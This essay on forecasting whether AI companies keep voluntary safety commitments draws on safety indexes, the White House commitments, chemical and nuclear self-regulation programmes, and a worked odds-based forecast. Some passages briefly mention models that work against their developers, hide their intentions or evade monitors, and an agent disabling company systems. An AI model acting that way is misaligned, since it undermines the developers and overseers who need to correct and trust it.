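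The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers much more than whether companies keep their promises. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. They also sent a survey to each of the nine companies, and five returned it. Seven reviewers then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades on the American scale, from 4 points for an A to 0 for an F.

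| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Summer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

OpenAI's fall is tiny, since a score of 2.30 would have earned it a C+, and part of the report still gives it that grade. Some changes may also come from changes in the method, because the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and a new expert joined the panel. For the first time, xAI did not return the survey, so the reviewers had less evidence about it.

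The institute's views as a campaigning group affect what it measures. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. A company could keep all its promises and still do badly on this indicator. The indicator probably had little effect on the ranking, because Z.ai's chief executive was the only leader of the nine companies to have signed the call, and Z.ai still received a D-.

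The three leading companies did best on information sharing, with grades from B- to B+, and worst on preparing for extreme risks from future systems, with grades from D to D+. This fits the idea that companies do the easy and visible things first, but nobody yet knows how to control such systems, so the low grades may also reflect the difficulty of the problem. Clearer evidence comes from OpenAI, which disclosed that outsiders finished testing a model only after its own staff had been using it widely for some time. Customers and journalists can check whether a test finished before a public release, but they seldom know when a company starts using a model internally.

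*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of how openly they describe their models, including the data and computing power behind them and how people use them. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta fell from 60 to 31, but that the criteria changed between the two editions. The lower scores may therefore partly reflect stricter criteria rather than less openness.

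Some companies clearly became more secretive. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Disclosure had increased in 2024, when the researchers first asked companies to submit their own reports. Companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. A direct request and a public ranking can evidently persuade companies to disclose more, at least for a while.

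The researchers openly favour greater transparency and treat disclosure as good in itself. One of them, Kevin Klyman, joined Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores. He and Rishi Bommasani also worked on the White House study, which took its method from an earlier edition of the index. The two scorecards are therefore not fully independent, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected teams.

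### Cheap promises and costly ones

If self-interest matters as much as the compliance inequality implies, companies should more often keep promises that cost little, that outsiders can see, and that help sell their products. The table sets the White House scores beside rough ratings of cost and visibility. These ratings do not come from Wang and colleagues, and other people might rate the commitments differently.

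| Commitment | Cost of keeping it | Can outsiders see it? | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | Moderate | Yes | 84% (eight companies) |
| Reporting publicly on models | Low | Yes | 64% |
| Researching risks to society | Moderate | Partly | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | Low | Mostly not | 53% |
| Red-teaming | High | Partly | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | Moderate | Yes | 35% |
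| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | Low | Yes | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | High | No | 17% |

The four commitments that outsiders can easily see have an average score of 54%, compared with 40% for the other four. This is weak evidence that companies keep visible commitments better, because 15 of the 70 ways to choose four commitments out of eight (21%) would give an average of at least 54%. Without the commitment on marking audio and images, the other three visible commitments average 44%. The scoring method also favours visible commitments, because companies earn points only for what they publish.

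Cost seems to matter more. The two most expensive commitments average 26%, compared with 54% for the other six. Justified secrecy about model weights and red-teaming results could also explain part of this gap.

Comparisons within a single commitment are more convincing, because they involve the same companies and similar wording. All 16 companies published information about what their models can do, but only five published safety evaluations. Outsiders can read both equally easily, so visibility cannot explain the difference. Describing a model's abilities helps sell it, while a safety evaluation may put customers off. Similarly, all 16 had joined a forum for sharing information, but only OpenAI and Anthropic earned credit for sharing non-public information with the government.

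Some results don't fit the idea that companies keep promises that are cheap and visible. Eight companies scored zero on paying outsiders to report flaws, although such a scheme costs a large company little and has to be public to work. None of the 16 earned credit for helping citizens understand AI, which would also be cheap and visible. The scorers may have set a high standard for this second promise, which is vague. Companies may also gain little from either activity, and reports of flaws can embarrass them.

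Commercial benefit, which is r in the inequality, therefore explains the pattern better than low cost or visibility alone. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* supports this explanation. In the index, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest for describing how they built their models. Business customers often have to answer to their own regulators and clients for the software they buy, so they have reason to ask for this information.

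Eight commitments by one group of companies are too little evidence to establish how well AI developers keep their commitments in general. None of the eight carried a penalty, so they also can't show how penalties affect compliance. A forecaster could reasonably use them to judge which of two promises a company is more likely to keep, but not to set a precise probability for either.

### Members, early signers and large companies

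Early signing and membership of the Frontier Model Forum are both associated with high White House scores, but the two groups overlap almost completely, since all six Forum members were among the first seven signatories. The other early signatory, Inflection, scored 37%, similar to the companies that signed later. This suggests that membership is the better predictor, but Inflection is a single case, and an unusual one because Microsoft hired most of its staff in March 2024.

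Of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments, all six Forum members published a framework, compared with six of the other 14. Early signing made less difference, with ten of the original 16 companies publishing one, compared with two of the four that joined later. The four Forum members graded in the institute's AI Safety Index took the top four places.

The transparency index does not fit this pattern. The five Forum members it covers all ranked in the middle, well below IBM, which is not a member and scored only 53% on the White House commitments. Wan and colleagues suggest that the biggest developers want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. Membership may therefore help predict whether a company tests its models and writes safety policies, but not how open it is in general.

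A company's size alone is a poor predictor of compliance. Apple is one of the largest companies in the world and had the lowest White House score. Samsung and IBM had not published the frameworks they promised at Seoul, while Magic, a small start-up, had.

The link between Forum membership and compliance could largely reflect which companies join. Members build the most advanced models, the ones the commitments were written for, and they employed safety researchers before signing any commitments. The Forum may also help its members comply, since it publishes technical guides on implementing safety frameworks. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, but nobody had scored them on the White House commitments before then, so there is no way to tell whether they improved after joining.

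A forecaster can use Forum membership to help predict whether a company will keep its commitments, even without knowing if membership improves compliance, as long as the same kinds of companies keep joining. If a company with a poor safety record joined, the forecaster should raise their estimate only slightly, because the company would not yet have the research teams and habits that earlier members had when they joined.

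## What voluntary safety programmes in other industries predict

Few AI companies have made safety commitments, mostly after 2022, so researchers can hardly separate the effects of a commitment from existing differences between companies that make one and companies that don't. Older industries have better data. Chemical manufacturers and US nuclear operators have run voluntary safety programmes for decades, and large American factories have had to report their toxic emissions since 1987. Researchers can therefore compare the behaviour of programme members with that of other companies. Studies of these programmes also follow firms, whereas most of the experiments on motives followed individuals.

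### Responsible Care

In October 1989 the main trade association of US chemical companies launched a programme called Responsible Care. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry was falling, from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The association made every member adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. For example, the codes required each company to have a continuing programme to reduce waste, but the company chose how much to reduce. Each company's chief executive signed a yearly self-assessment that nobody outside the company had to verify. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for failing to follow the codes.

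*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members polluted less as a result. It followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. It weighted each chemical by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol, and compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant of its size in its part of the industry.

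Companies that joined Responsible Care were larger and better known than non-members, and polluted more for their size and sector. After joining, they reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, so they have stronger evidence that the programme didn't help than that it did harm. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could have advertised a real reduction in its own emissions as an achievement of Responsible Care.

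This comparison could mislead if companies joined because they found it hard to cut pollution, since their slow progress would then reflect that difficulty and not the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for influences on a company's decision to join that should not directly affect pollution at the plant under study. For instance, local pressure on a company's plant in New Jersey might persuade the whole company to join, but it gives the company no direct reason to change a plant in Louisiana. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so this increase was equivalent to losing nearly four years of progress.

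The size of that estimate depends on the method. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no significant average effect in an earlier draft, which used a smaller sample and measured pollution per employee. None of these analyses found that members cut pollution more than they otherwise would have.

Joining a voluntary safety programme could make a company less careful if membership alone gives it a reputation for being careful, because it would no longer need to comply to earn that reputation. King and Lenox describe this as a "smoke screen": outsiders who cannot tell careful members from careless ones have less reason to press the worst of them.

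### The same programme and industrial accidents

The best evidence that Responsible Care did some good comes from the same researchers who found the increase in pollution. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, a reduction of roughly 15% from the same baseline. Even the smaller reduction implies savings of $180 million a year, and it came before the programme required any outside inspection.

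A plausible explanation for the difference is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and can kill its own staff, while toxic emissions mostly harm other people. A company that already wants to prevent explosions will willingly use advice from its competitors. Members met often to exchange such advice, which could therefore work without penalties.

If AI companies behave the same way, voluntary programmes should help most with failures that damage the developer, such as an agent that disables its own company's systems. They should help less with misuse that harms strangers and is hard to trace back to a model. Nobody has tested this prediction on AI developers.

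From 2005 the association required members to obtain certification from independent auditors. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members with non-members before and after the change in a sample of 821 plants and found no detectable effect on emissions. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* reports a similar result for accidents at 1,460 facilities. Both analyses could have missed a small benefit, but the results are evidence against the idea that any outside audit will make a weak programme effective.

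The content of the codes may explain their disappointing results. An auditor who checks whether a company has a waste-reduction programme can certify the company without checking how much waste it produces. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors measured the pollution itself, and someone else checked their readings. A review that confirms only that an AI developer has a safety committee and a written testing procedure would resemble the chemical industry's certification more than the Gujarat audits.

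### Nuclear operators and their peers

US electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant. INPO inspects each plant with teams that include experienced staff from other operators, and scores the plant from 1 (best) to 4. It does not publish the results, which makes it easier for staff to speak openly but leaves the public unable to check them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes INPO as having authority to press individual members for change.

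Two financial incentives support INPO's authority. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the operators jointly own, requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's scores when setting premiums. Federal law also requires every operator to pay a "retrospective premium" if an accident's damage exceeds the responsible plant's insurance. This premium, which the NRC has examined in a report to Congress, is now up to about $160 million per reactor. A company with ten reactors could therefore owe up to about $1.6 billion for an accident at a plant it does not own.

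Besides the insurers, operators face a regulator, the NRC, that can close a plant. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice given the NRC its own assessment of a member, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. Operators seldom need to see this happen before they take INPO's inspectors seriously.

INPO has an excellent reputation. Joseph Rees, in his 1994 book on it, credited it with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, who works for INPO, called the industry's improvement over 40 years "pretty remarkable" and gave most of the credit to the operators' own teams. But every US operator belongs to INPO, so there are no non-members for comparison, and the NRC was tightening its own rules after Three Mile Island. Safety improved under the two together, so we cannot tell how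 much INPO would have achieved without the NRC.

Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, argues that INPO pursues safety with no regard to cost. A nuclear operator may be able to recover such costs from customers who cannot go elsewhere, but an AI developer whose rival is about to release a model cannot rely on its customers staying.

### Self-policing under environmental law

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) waives or greatly reduces the punitive part of a company's fine if the company finds its own violation, reports it promptly, corrects it and takes steps to prevent another. Some companies that use this policy improve their conduct, while others may want only the lower fine.

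In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) used records of industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to study which companies kept their commitments to regulate themselves. Companies were more likely to do so when regulators closely watched both them and their competitors, and when the companies had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Companies with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to keep their commitments.

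The finding about threats can be reconciled with INPO's dependence on a strong regulator if close inspection of the whole industry assures a willing company that its rivals cannot cheat, while a threat aimed at one company makes its promise look like a way to escape punishment. The threat may also have displaced an existing motive to comply, or drawn promises from companies that never had one. Under any of these explanations, a forecaster should give less credit to a promise made during an investigation.

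Short and Toffel found that companies are more likely to keep their commitments to self-regulate when regulators monitor them heavily and when they make those commitments without an explicit threat of sanctions. The White House commitments of 2023 met the condition about threats because they had no penalties, but they didn't meet the one about surveillance because they had no monitoring.

### What the successful programmes had in common

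| Programme | Who checks members | What a poor performer risks | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before certification | The company itself | Embarrassment among other members | Pollution no better, and perhaps worse; fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care after 2005 | Outside certifiers | Loss of certification | No detectable further change |
| INPO | Inspectors from other operators | Higher premiums and action by the NRC | Large improvement, with no comparison group |
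| EPA self-policing | The company, with regulators inspecting the industry | The ordinary legal penalty | Better conduct under close surveillance, but less among past offenders |

Andrew King later drew a similar list of conditions from his research. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he writes that effective programmes discipline members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, evaluate them impartially, and give them a forum for revising the rules. The chemical industry had a powerful regulator too, but the EPA did not enforce the association's codes. A regulator helps a voluntary programme only if it can find out about bad results and acts on them.

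Customers can sometimes pressure companies to comply with voluntary standards. ISO 14001 is an international standard for managing a company's environmental impact, and certification requires an outside audit. In the United States, Potoski and Prakash found that joining improved plants' compliance with government regulations, even though the standard carries no fines. They suggest that audits discourage deliberate violations, while the required procedures help companies notice accidental ones. However, *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards* (Christmann and Taylor, 2005) found that certified firms in China chose how fully to comply based partly on how closely their customers monitored them and whether they expected those customers to punish lapses.

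Forecasters can easily misjudge a programme that has neither penalties nor rewards, as another apparent success shows. In 1991 the EPA invited companies to join 33/50, a plan to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% and then by 50%. One early evaluation found that the programme significantly reduced releases. According to Innes and Sam (2008), later researchers argued that the effect disappears once they allow for changes over time unrelated to the programme. The scores for the White House commitments leave the same doubt about whether the promises changed anything.

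### How far AI resembles these industries

The small number of firms in AI favours compliance. Six companies signed the White House Accord, compared with INPO's 27 members when the NRC described it and the chemical association's roughly 180. A small group can monitor its members more easily, and a very large member may gain enough from the industry's reputation to comply even if others do not. King and Lenox give DuPont as an example.

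But the group of AI developers changes quickly. xAI and DeepSeek were founded in 2023, and by 2026 both were prominent enough for the Future of Life Institute to grade them. Newcomers have less reputation to lose and may see an existing programme as a burden designed by others. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that even in nuclear power, several start-ups are balking at joining INPO.

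A serious accident at one AI company would hurt the others too, because it could bring strict laws for all of them, as the chemical companies feared after Bhopal. This should make the leading developers more willing to help one another with safety than ordinary competitors would be. But a developer can also gain customers from a rival's accident, and it doesn't have to help compensate the victims. Reputation alone did not keep members of Responsible Care from free riding. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect a reputation by changing what the public thinks without fixing the underlying problem. A compulsory insurance pool for AI developers would put them in a position closer to that of the nuclear operators.

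Harm from AI is much harder to measure than pollution. King and Lenox could judge chemical companies because every large plant had to report its emissions by law, and they warned that a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. AI has no comparable register, and companies' own incident counts are no substitute. The worst harms that safety frameworks address have never occurred, so their absence doesn't show which companies are careful. Based on this difference alone, forecasters should expect less compliance than the older cases suggest, especially with promises about rare catastrophes.

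The pace of change also makes peer inspection less likely to work in AI. A reactor runs for decades, but AI developers replace their models within months, so a two-year inspection cycle could miss several generations. An inspector from another nuclear plant also usually knows what good practice looks like, while for some AI dangers, such as a model that hides its intentions, nobody yet knows which precautions work. Peer advice can still help where good practice is well established, as in network security, which is also where failures would hurt developers themselves the most.

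Competition may be the largest difference between the nuclear industry and AI. When US nuclear operators founded INPO, most did not compete for the same customers and regulators set many of their prices. An operator therefore lost little by showing its methods to a colleague from another company, whereas an AI developer would be showing them to a rival. Antitrust law may also already discourage AI companies from making joint agreements, and King and Lenox give it as one reason for the chemical association's limited power over its members.

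Rivalry between countries makes restraint even harder, because a developer can argue that a delay helps a foreign competitor outside any American programme. US nuclear operators do not face this pressure, since they do not lose customers to Chinese reactors. Still, nuclear operators have cooperated across a much deeper political divide. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, they created the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which included both Western and Soviet plants. Members could share ways to avoid accidents without losing customers. AI companies from rival countries might similarly share information about containment failures long before they could agree to slow down.

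On balance, AI developers in late 2026 are closer to the early members of Responsible Care than to nuclear operators. They largely write their own standards, they can gain credit by signing, and a poor evaluation seldom has definite consequences for them. California and the EU can now impose fines, which Responsible Care lacked, but American developers do not need a licence that a regulator could suspend after a bad inspection. If the auditors' reports under the White House Accord affected a developer's insurance, government contracts or permission to operate, INPO would be the better precedent.

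## How to turn the evidence into a forecast

To predict whether an AI developer will keep a particular promise, a forecaster has to combine very different kinds of evidence, from scorecards to lawsuits. One way to do it has four steps:

1. Turn the promise into a question that a stranger could answer yes or no after a set date.
2. Choose a base rate, meaning how often companies kept similar promises in the past.
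3. Adjust it for cost, detection, penalty, rivals' conduct, wording and support inside the company.
4. State a probability, and write down in advance which events would change it.

Nobody has tested this procedure on a large set of AI promises. Its main advantage is that others can see and dispute each judgement.

### Writing the question

The six companies that signed the White House Accord, for example, agreed to outside assessment of their safety controls. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the White House announced dates for some of the accord's terms after meeting the companies in December 2026. Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Each also "will aim" to have a board committee review its compliance by that January date.

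None of these milestones requires a company to publish anything. A forecaster might ask whether each of the six companies will publish an outside evaluator's assessment of its controls by 30 June 2027. But a company whose auditor reports only to the board could keep every term of the Accord and still count as a "no". That question measures openness, so predicting compliance with the Accord requires a different one.

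The terms also need definitions, because the companies could publish very different documents. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method. Here an assessment counts if an outside organisation reached its own conclusion about whether at least one safety control works, and the public can read that conclusion. An announcement that an audit took place is not enough. The work must also have started after the companies signed the Accord on 29 September 2026. Otherwise the public summary of last summer's review of OpenAI's monitors might already count as OpenAI's assessment.

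Some cases will still be hard to settle. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and Zvi compares its role to contract work. Under the definition above, Goodfire counts only if it publishes its own conclusion about a control. Elon Musk signed the Accord for xAI, but the White House's December list names SpaceX, so the question should cover whichever company develops the Grok models.

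Wang and colleagues took each of their 30 indicators word for word from the White House commitments. This stopped them from adding demands the companies had never accepted, but it also carried over vague words such as "empower". A forecaster can define such words, but only before the outcome is known.

### Choosing a base rate

No earlier promise matches this one exactly. Five of the 16 White House signatories had published safety evaluations (31%), and nine of the 17 companies that still owed a safety framework after the Seoul summit had produced one by December 2025 (53%). The White House promise is closer in subject, but the Seoul promise had a deadline. A starting point of 40%, between the two rates, is a judgement. Someone who gave more weight to the lack of any duty to publish might start at 25%.

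### Adjusting for the six factors

The adjustments are easiest to make in odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 40% is odds of 40 to 60, or 0.67. The forecaster multiplies the odds by more than 1 for each factor that makes publication more likely and by less than 1 for each factor that makes it less likely. The table shows this calculation for OpenAI, with every multiplier chosen by judgement.

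| Factor | What to ask | Judgement for OpenAI | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | What will the company have to give up? | A report delays no release, though California could use a bad finding in court | 1.5 |
| Detection | Would outsiders notice a failure? | Yes, but they could also see whether companies kept the promises behind the base rate | 1 |
| Penalty | What would happen then? | The Accord has no penalty, and neither did those promises | 1 |
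| Rivals' conduct | Are competitors doing the same? | Anthropic also has an embedded evaluator | 1.25 |
| Wording | Does any text state the duty clearly? | Apollo Research plans two public reports under its agreement with OpenAI | 4 |
| Internal support | Will people with influence push for it? | OpenAI has dismissed three researchers who favoured openness with evaluators | 0.8 |

The multipliers have a product of 6, which raises the odds from 0.67 to 4, or a probability of 80%. A starting probability of 25% would give 67% instead.

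Most of the increase comes from Apollo's agreement. Under the terms Zvi quotes, one report will cover whether training encouraged models to work against their developers, and the other will cover testing, use inside the company, and whether monitors could detect such behaviour. Only the second clearly assesses controls. Even if Apollo's four months at OpenAI began in January, some weeks would remain before the deadline. But OpenAI's protocols allow disclosure periods before publication, and a long one could delay the report past June. Transluce's separate assessment gives OpenAI a second chance of a "yes".

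Multiplying in this way exaggerates the result if the forecaster counts one fact under two factors. For example, California's lawsuit could count as a drawback of publishing or as part of the penalty for secrecy. A forecaster should include it in both only if they can identify two distinct effects.

### From one company to six

If all six companies were as likely to publish as OpenAI (80%) and their decisions were independent, the chance that all six would publish would be 0.8⁶, or about 26%. At least one would probably fail to publish.

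The same government, customers and news affect all six companies, so their decisions are not fully independent. Suppose there is a two-thirds chance that public pressure is strong, in which case each company has a 95% chance of publishing, and a one-third chance that it is weak, in which case each has a 50% chance. Each company's overall chance is 80%, but the chance that all six publish is about 50%, compared with 26% if their decisions were independent. Shared pressure also makes it more likely that several will fail to publish together.

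In practice the six are far from equally likely to publish. The table gives a judgement for each.

| Company | Probability | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 80% | Agreements that provide for public reports |
| Anthropic | 75% | An embedded evaluator since September, but unsettled standards for reporting |
| Google | 45% | A fairly good record on testing, and a safety framework |
| Meta | 35% | A safety framework, but a refusal to sign the EU's Code of Practice |
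| Nvidia | 15% | Mainly a chipmaker, so few customers will ask about its models |
| xAI | 15% | Low grades, and no reply to the latest AI Safety Index survey |

These probabilities add up to 2.65, so the forecaster should expect two or three companies to publish. If the decisions were independent, the chance that all six publish would be about 0.2%. However closely the decisions are linked, that chance cannot be higher than 15%, because it requires both Nvidia and xAI to publish.

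The most plausible way for all six companies to publish in time is for the government to demand it. If there is a 10% chance of that, and each company would then have an 85% chance of publishing in time, the chance that all six do so by this route is about 4%, which is also the final forecast. That forecast depends almost entirely on the 10%, which is the least certain judgement.

Several events should change the forecast. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that a new federal task force, announced on 4 October, will produce a report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027. If the task force recommends public assessments and the White House agrees, the 10% might rise to 30%, and the forecast for all six to about 11%. If Nvidia names an auditor whose contract allows it to publish, the probability for Nvidia might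 rise from 15% to 50%. If a company names no auditor by the end of December, that is harder to interpret, because the company could have hired one without telling the public.

### The Dutch Table of Eleven

Dutch officials have long used a similar checklist, the Table of Eleven. According to *Compliance*, a chapter that adapts the checklist into 14 questions, Dick Ruimschotel developed it with the Dutch Ministry of Justice to help the government judge whether it could enforce a new law well enough for people to comply. Inspectorates can also use the checklist to find out why people break an existing rule. The table below compares the checklist's eleven dimensions with the factors used here.

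| Group | Dimensions of the Table of Eleven | Nearest factor here |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous compliance | Knowledge and clarity of the rules | Wording |
| | Costs and benefits | Cost |
| | Acceptance of the rule; respect for authority | Internal support |
| | Social control by people around the offender | Rivals' conduct and internal support |
| Control | Chance that somebody reports a breach; chance of inspection; chance that an inspection finds the breach; how well inspectors target likely offenders | Detection |
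| Sanctions | Chance of a sanction after detection; its severity | Penalty |

The Dutch version is better on detection, which it divides into four parts. For an AI developer, a forecaster would ask separately whether staff will report a breach, whether anyone inspects the company, and whether an inspector would recognise a breach. The Dutch version is weaker on competition, because social control covers only part of how a rival can affect a company's plans. It also assumes the rule is fixed, whereas an AI developer can rewrite its own policy. Its eleven dimensions do not include a base rate.

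There is some evidence that the Table's factors affect compliance, but much less that forecasts based on the Table come true. Dutch researchers used the Table to choose which explanations to test in a survey about two regulatory laws. A random element in the survey hid what each person had admitted, so respondents could be honest about breaches. Social norms, deterrence and the gains from breaking the rule helped explain who complied, but knowledge of the rules and a general tendency to obey did not. The strength of the factors that helped differed considerably between the two laws, which is a reason to set the multipliers afresh for each promise. The survey also dealt with breaches that people had already committed, which are easier to explain than new ones are to predict.

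*Simulating compliance behaviour for effective inspection strategies using agent based modelling* (Van Asselt, Osinga and Bremmers, 2016) builds the Table's eleven factors into a computer simulation of Dutch entrepreneurs. Inspectors can use the model to compare strategies before trying them. It includes the influence of groups as well as individual choices, but its results depend on the Table being right.

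### A back-test on Altman's pledge

Forecasters can test the procedure on Altman's September pledge of "employee-like access", since part of the outcome is known. They might have asked whether, by 5 December, any outside assessor would have access comparable to that of an OpenAI employee studying the same subject.

The average White House score for red-teaming, 35%, is a reasonable base rate, because red-teaming also requires a company to let outsiders examine its models. That gives odds of 0.54. The forecaster halves the odds because real access would expose trade secrets, and halves them again because Altman set no deadline and did not define "employee-like". The assessors would know at once if they lacked access, and Anthropic had already made the same promise. Each of these facts raises the odds by half. The forecaster makes no adjustment for penalties, because there were none, or for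 support inside OpenAI, because outsiders knew too little about it. The final odds are 0.30, or a probability of about 23%.

A 70% probability seems reasonable for the weaker claim that OpenAI would have signed terms with one embedded assessor by that date, because signing is easy and visible, and a rival had already named its own assessor.

OpenAI signed four agreements in November, so the answer to the weaker question is "yes", but the answer to the stronger one looks like "no". Mother Jones reports that METR wrote in October that outside researchers would ideally have access to code and infrastructure, including training code, comparable to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Zvi notes that OpenAI linked the agreements to the Accord without mentioning Altman's pledge. He reads this as a retreat to an easier promise, though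 he hopes the pilots will lead to something better. Because the pledge had no deadline, OpenAI could still keep it in 2027.

The procedure did well on both questions, but this is much less impressive than it looks, because the multipliers were chosen after the result was known. If the forecaster had reduced the odds by only a fifth for cost and made no adjustment for wording, the forecast for the stronger question would have been 49%. Those choices would have seemed sensible in September, when Altman had just put his own reputation behind the pledge. The definition of access also benefits from hindsight, since METR published its description a month after he spoke.

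A fairer test would use a long list of old promises, including dull ones, and ask people who don't know the outcomes to estimate the probability that each was kept. They should see only what was public on the date of each forecast. They could then update their estimates as more became public, for instance on 22 September, when OpenAI published four priorities and seven principles for assessors, as Constantin reported. A company that later adds its own conditions to a broad pledge is less likely to keep it in full.

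### Scoring forecasts

The Brier score measures how far a probability was from what happened. The forecaster writes the outcome as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't, subtracts it from the probability, and squares the difference. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose that by 30 June OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published assessments and the other three have not. The forecasts in the earlier table would then score

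(0.2² + 0.25² + 0.55² + 0.35² + 0.15² + 0.15²) / 6 ≈ 0.095

A forecaster who gave all six companies the 40% base rate would score 0.26, so in this case the adjustments would have helped. This comparison matters more than the score itself, because a forecaster who gives a 4% chance to each of a series of events that almost never happen will score close to 0 without knowing anything about AI companies.

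Six results from one accord are too few to judge a forecasting method, especially since shared pressure can make them all turn out the same way. Over many forecasts, events given a probability of about 80% should happen about 80% of the time.

Other people's forecasts are a useful check. On platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold, anyone can forecast dated questions, including some about AI companies. Expert panels have more often been asked what AI will be able to do than whether its developers will keep their promises. A forecaster should settle on a number before looking at anyone else's, then compare the exact wording of the questions, because a high probability that a company will hire an auditor is little help in predicting whether it will publish the auditor's findings.

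### Common errors

Before relying on a chief executive's word, a forecaster should find out who has to carry it out and what that person stands to lose. Altman made the pledge on access, but other people at OpenAI had to negotiate the terms. Mikita Balesni, one of the three dismissed researchers, wrote that in his last week there he saw outside auditors bargaining with OpenAI over small improvements in access. In the passage that Zvi quotes, Balesni says he asked colleagues why they were having these conversations at all, given the pledge, and nobody had a good answer.

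A company's silence is also hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues found that companies often remove old documents from their websites or bury them several layers deep, so a failed search is only weak evidence that nothing exists. Suppose half of all companies keep a certain promise, 60% of those publish proof, and companies that break it have nothing to publish. Out of 100 companies, 70 will be silent, and 20 of those will have kept the promise. The chance that a silent company has complied is therefore 29%, compared with 50% for all companies.

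A developer can have a good record mostly because its promises were easy to keep. One that has kept nine promises to publish blog posts and broken its only promise to delay a model has kept 90% of its promises, but that figure is almost useless for predicting whether it will keep its next promise to delay. The forecaster should count only promises about as demanding and specific as the one in question, even if this leaves very few cases and makes the forecast very uncertain.

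Finally, motives may change as the stakes grow. A company that once accepted a three-week delay may refuse one of six months, and nobody can tell from the first decision how much more its leaders would sacrifice. Their concern for the public might also grow if the danger became more obvious. A forecast made when a promise was easy to keep should therefore have an expiry date, and the forecaster should work through the six factors again when a rival catches up or a much more valuable model nears release.
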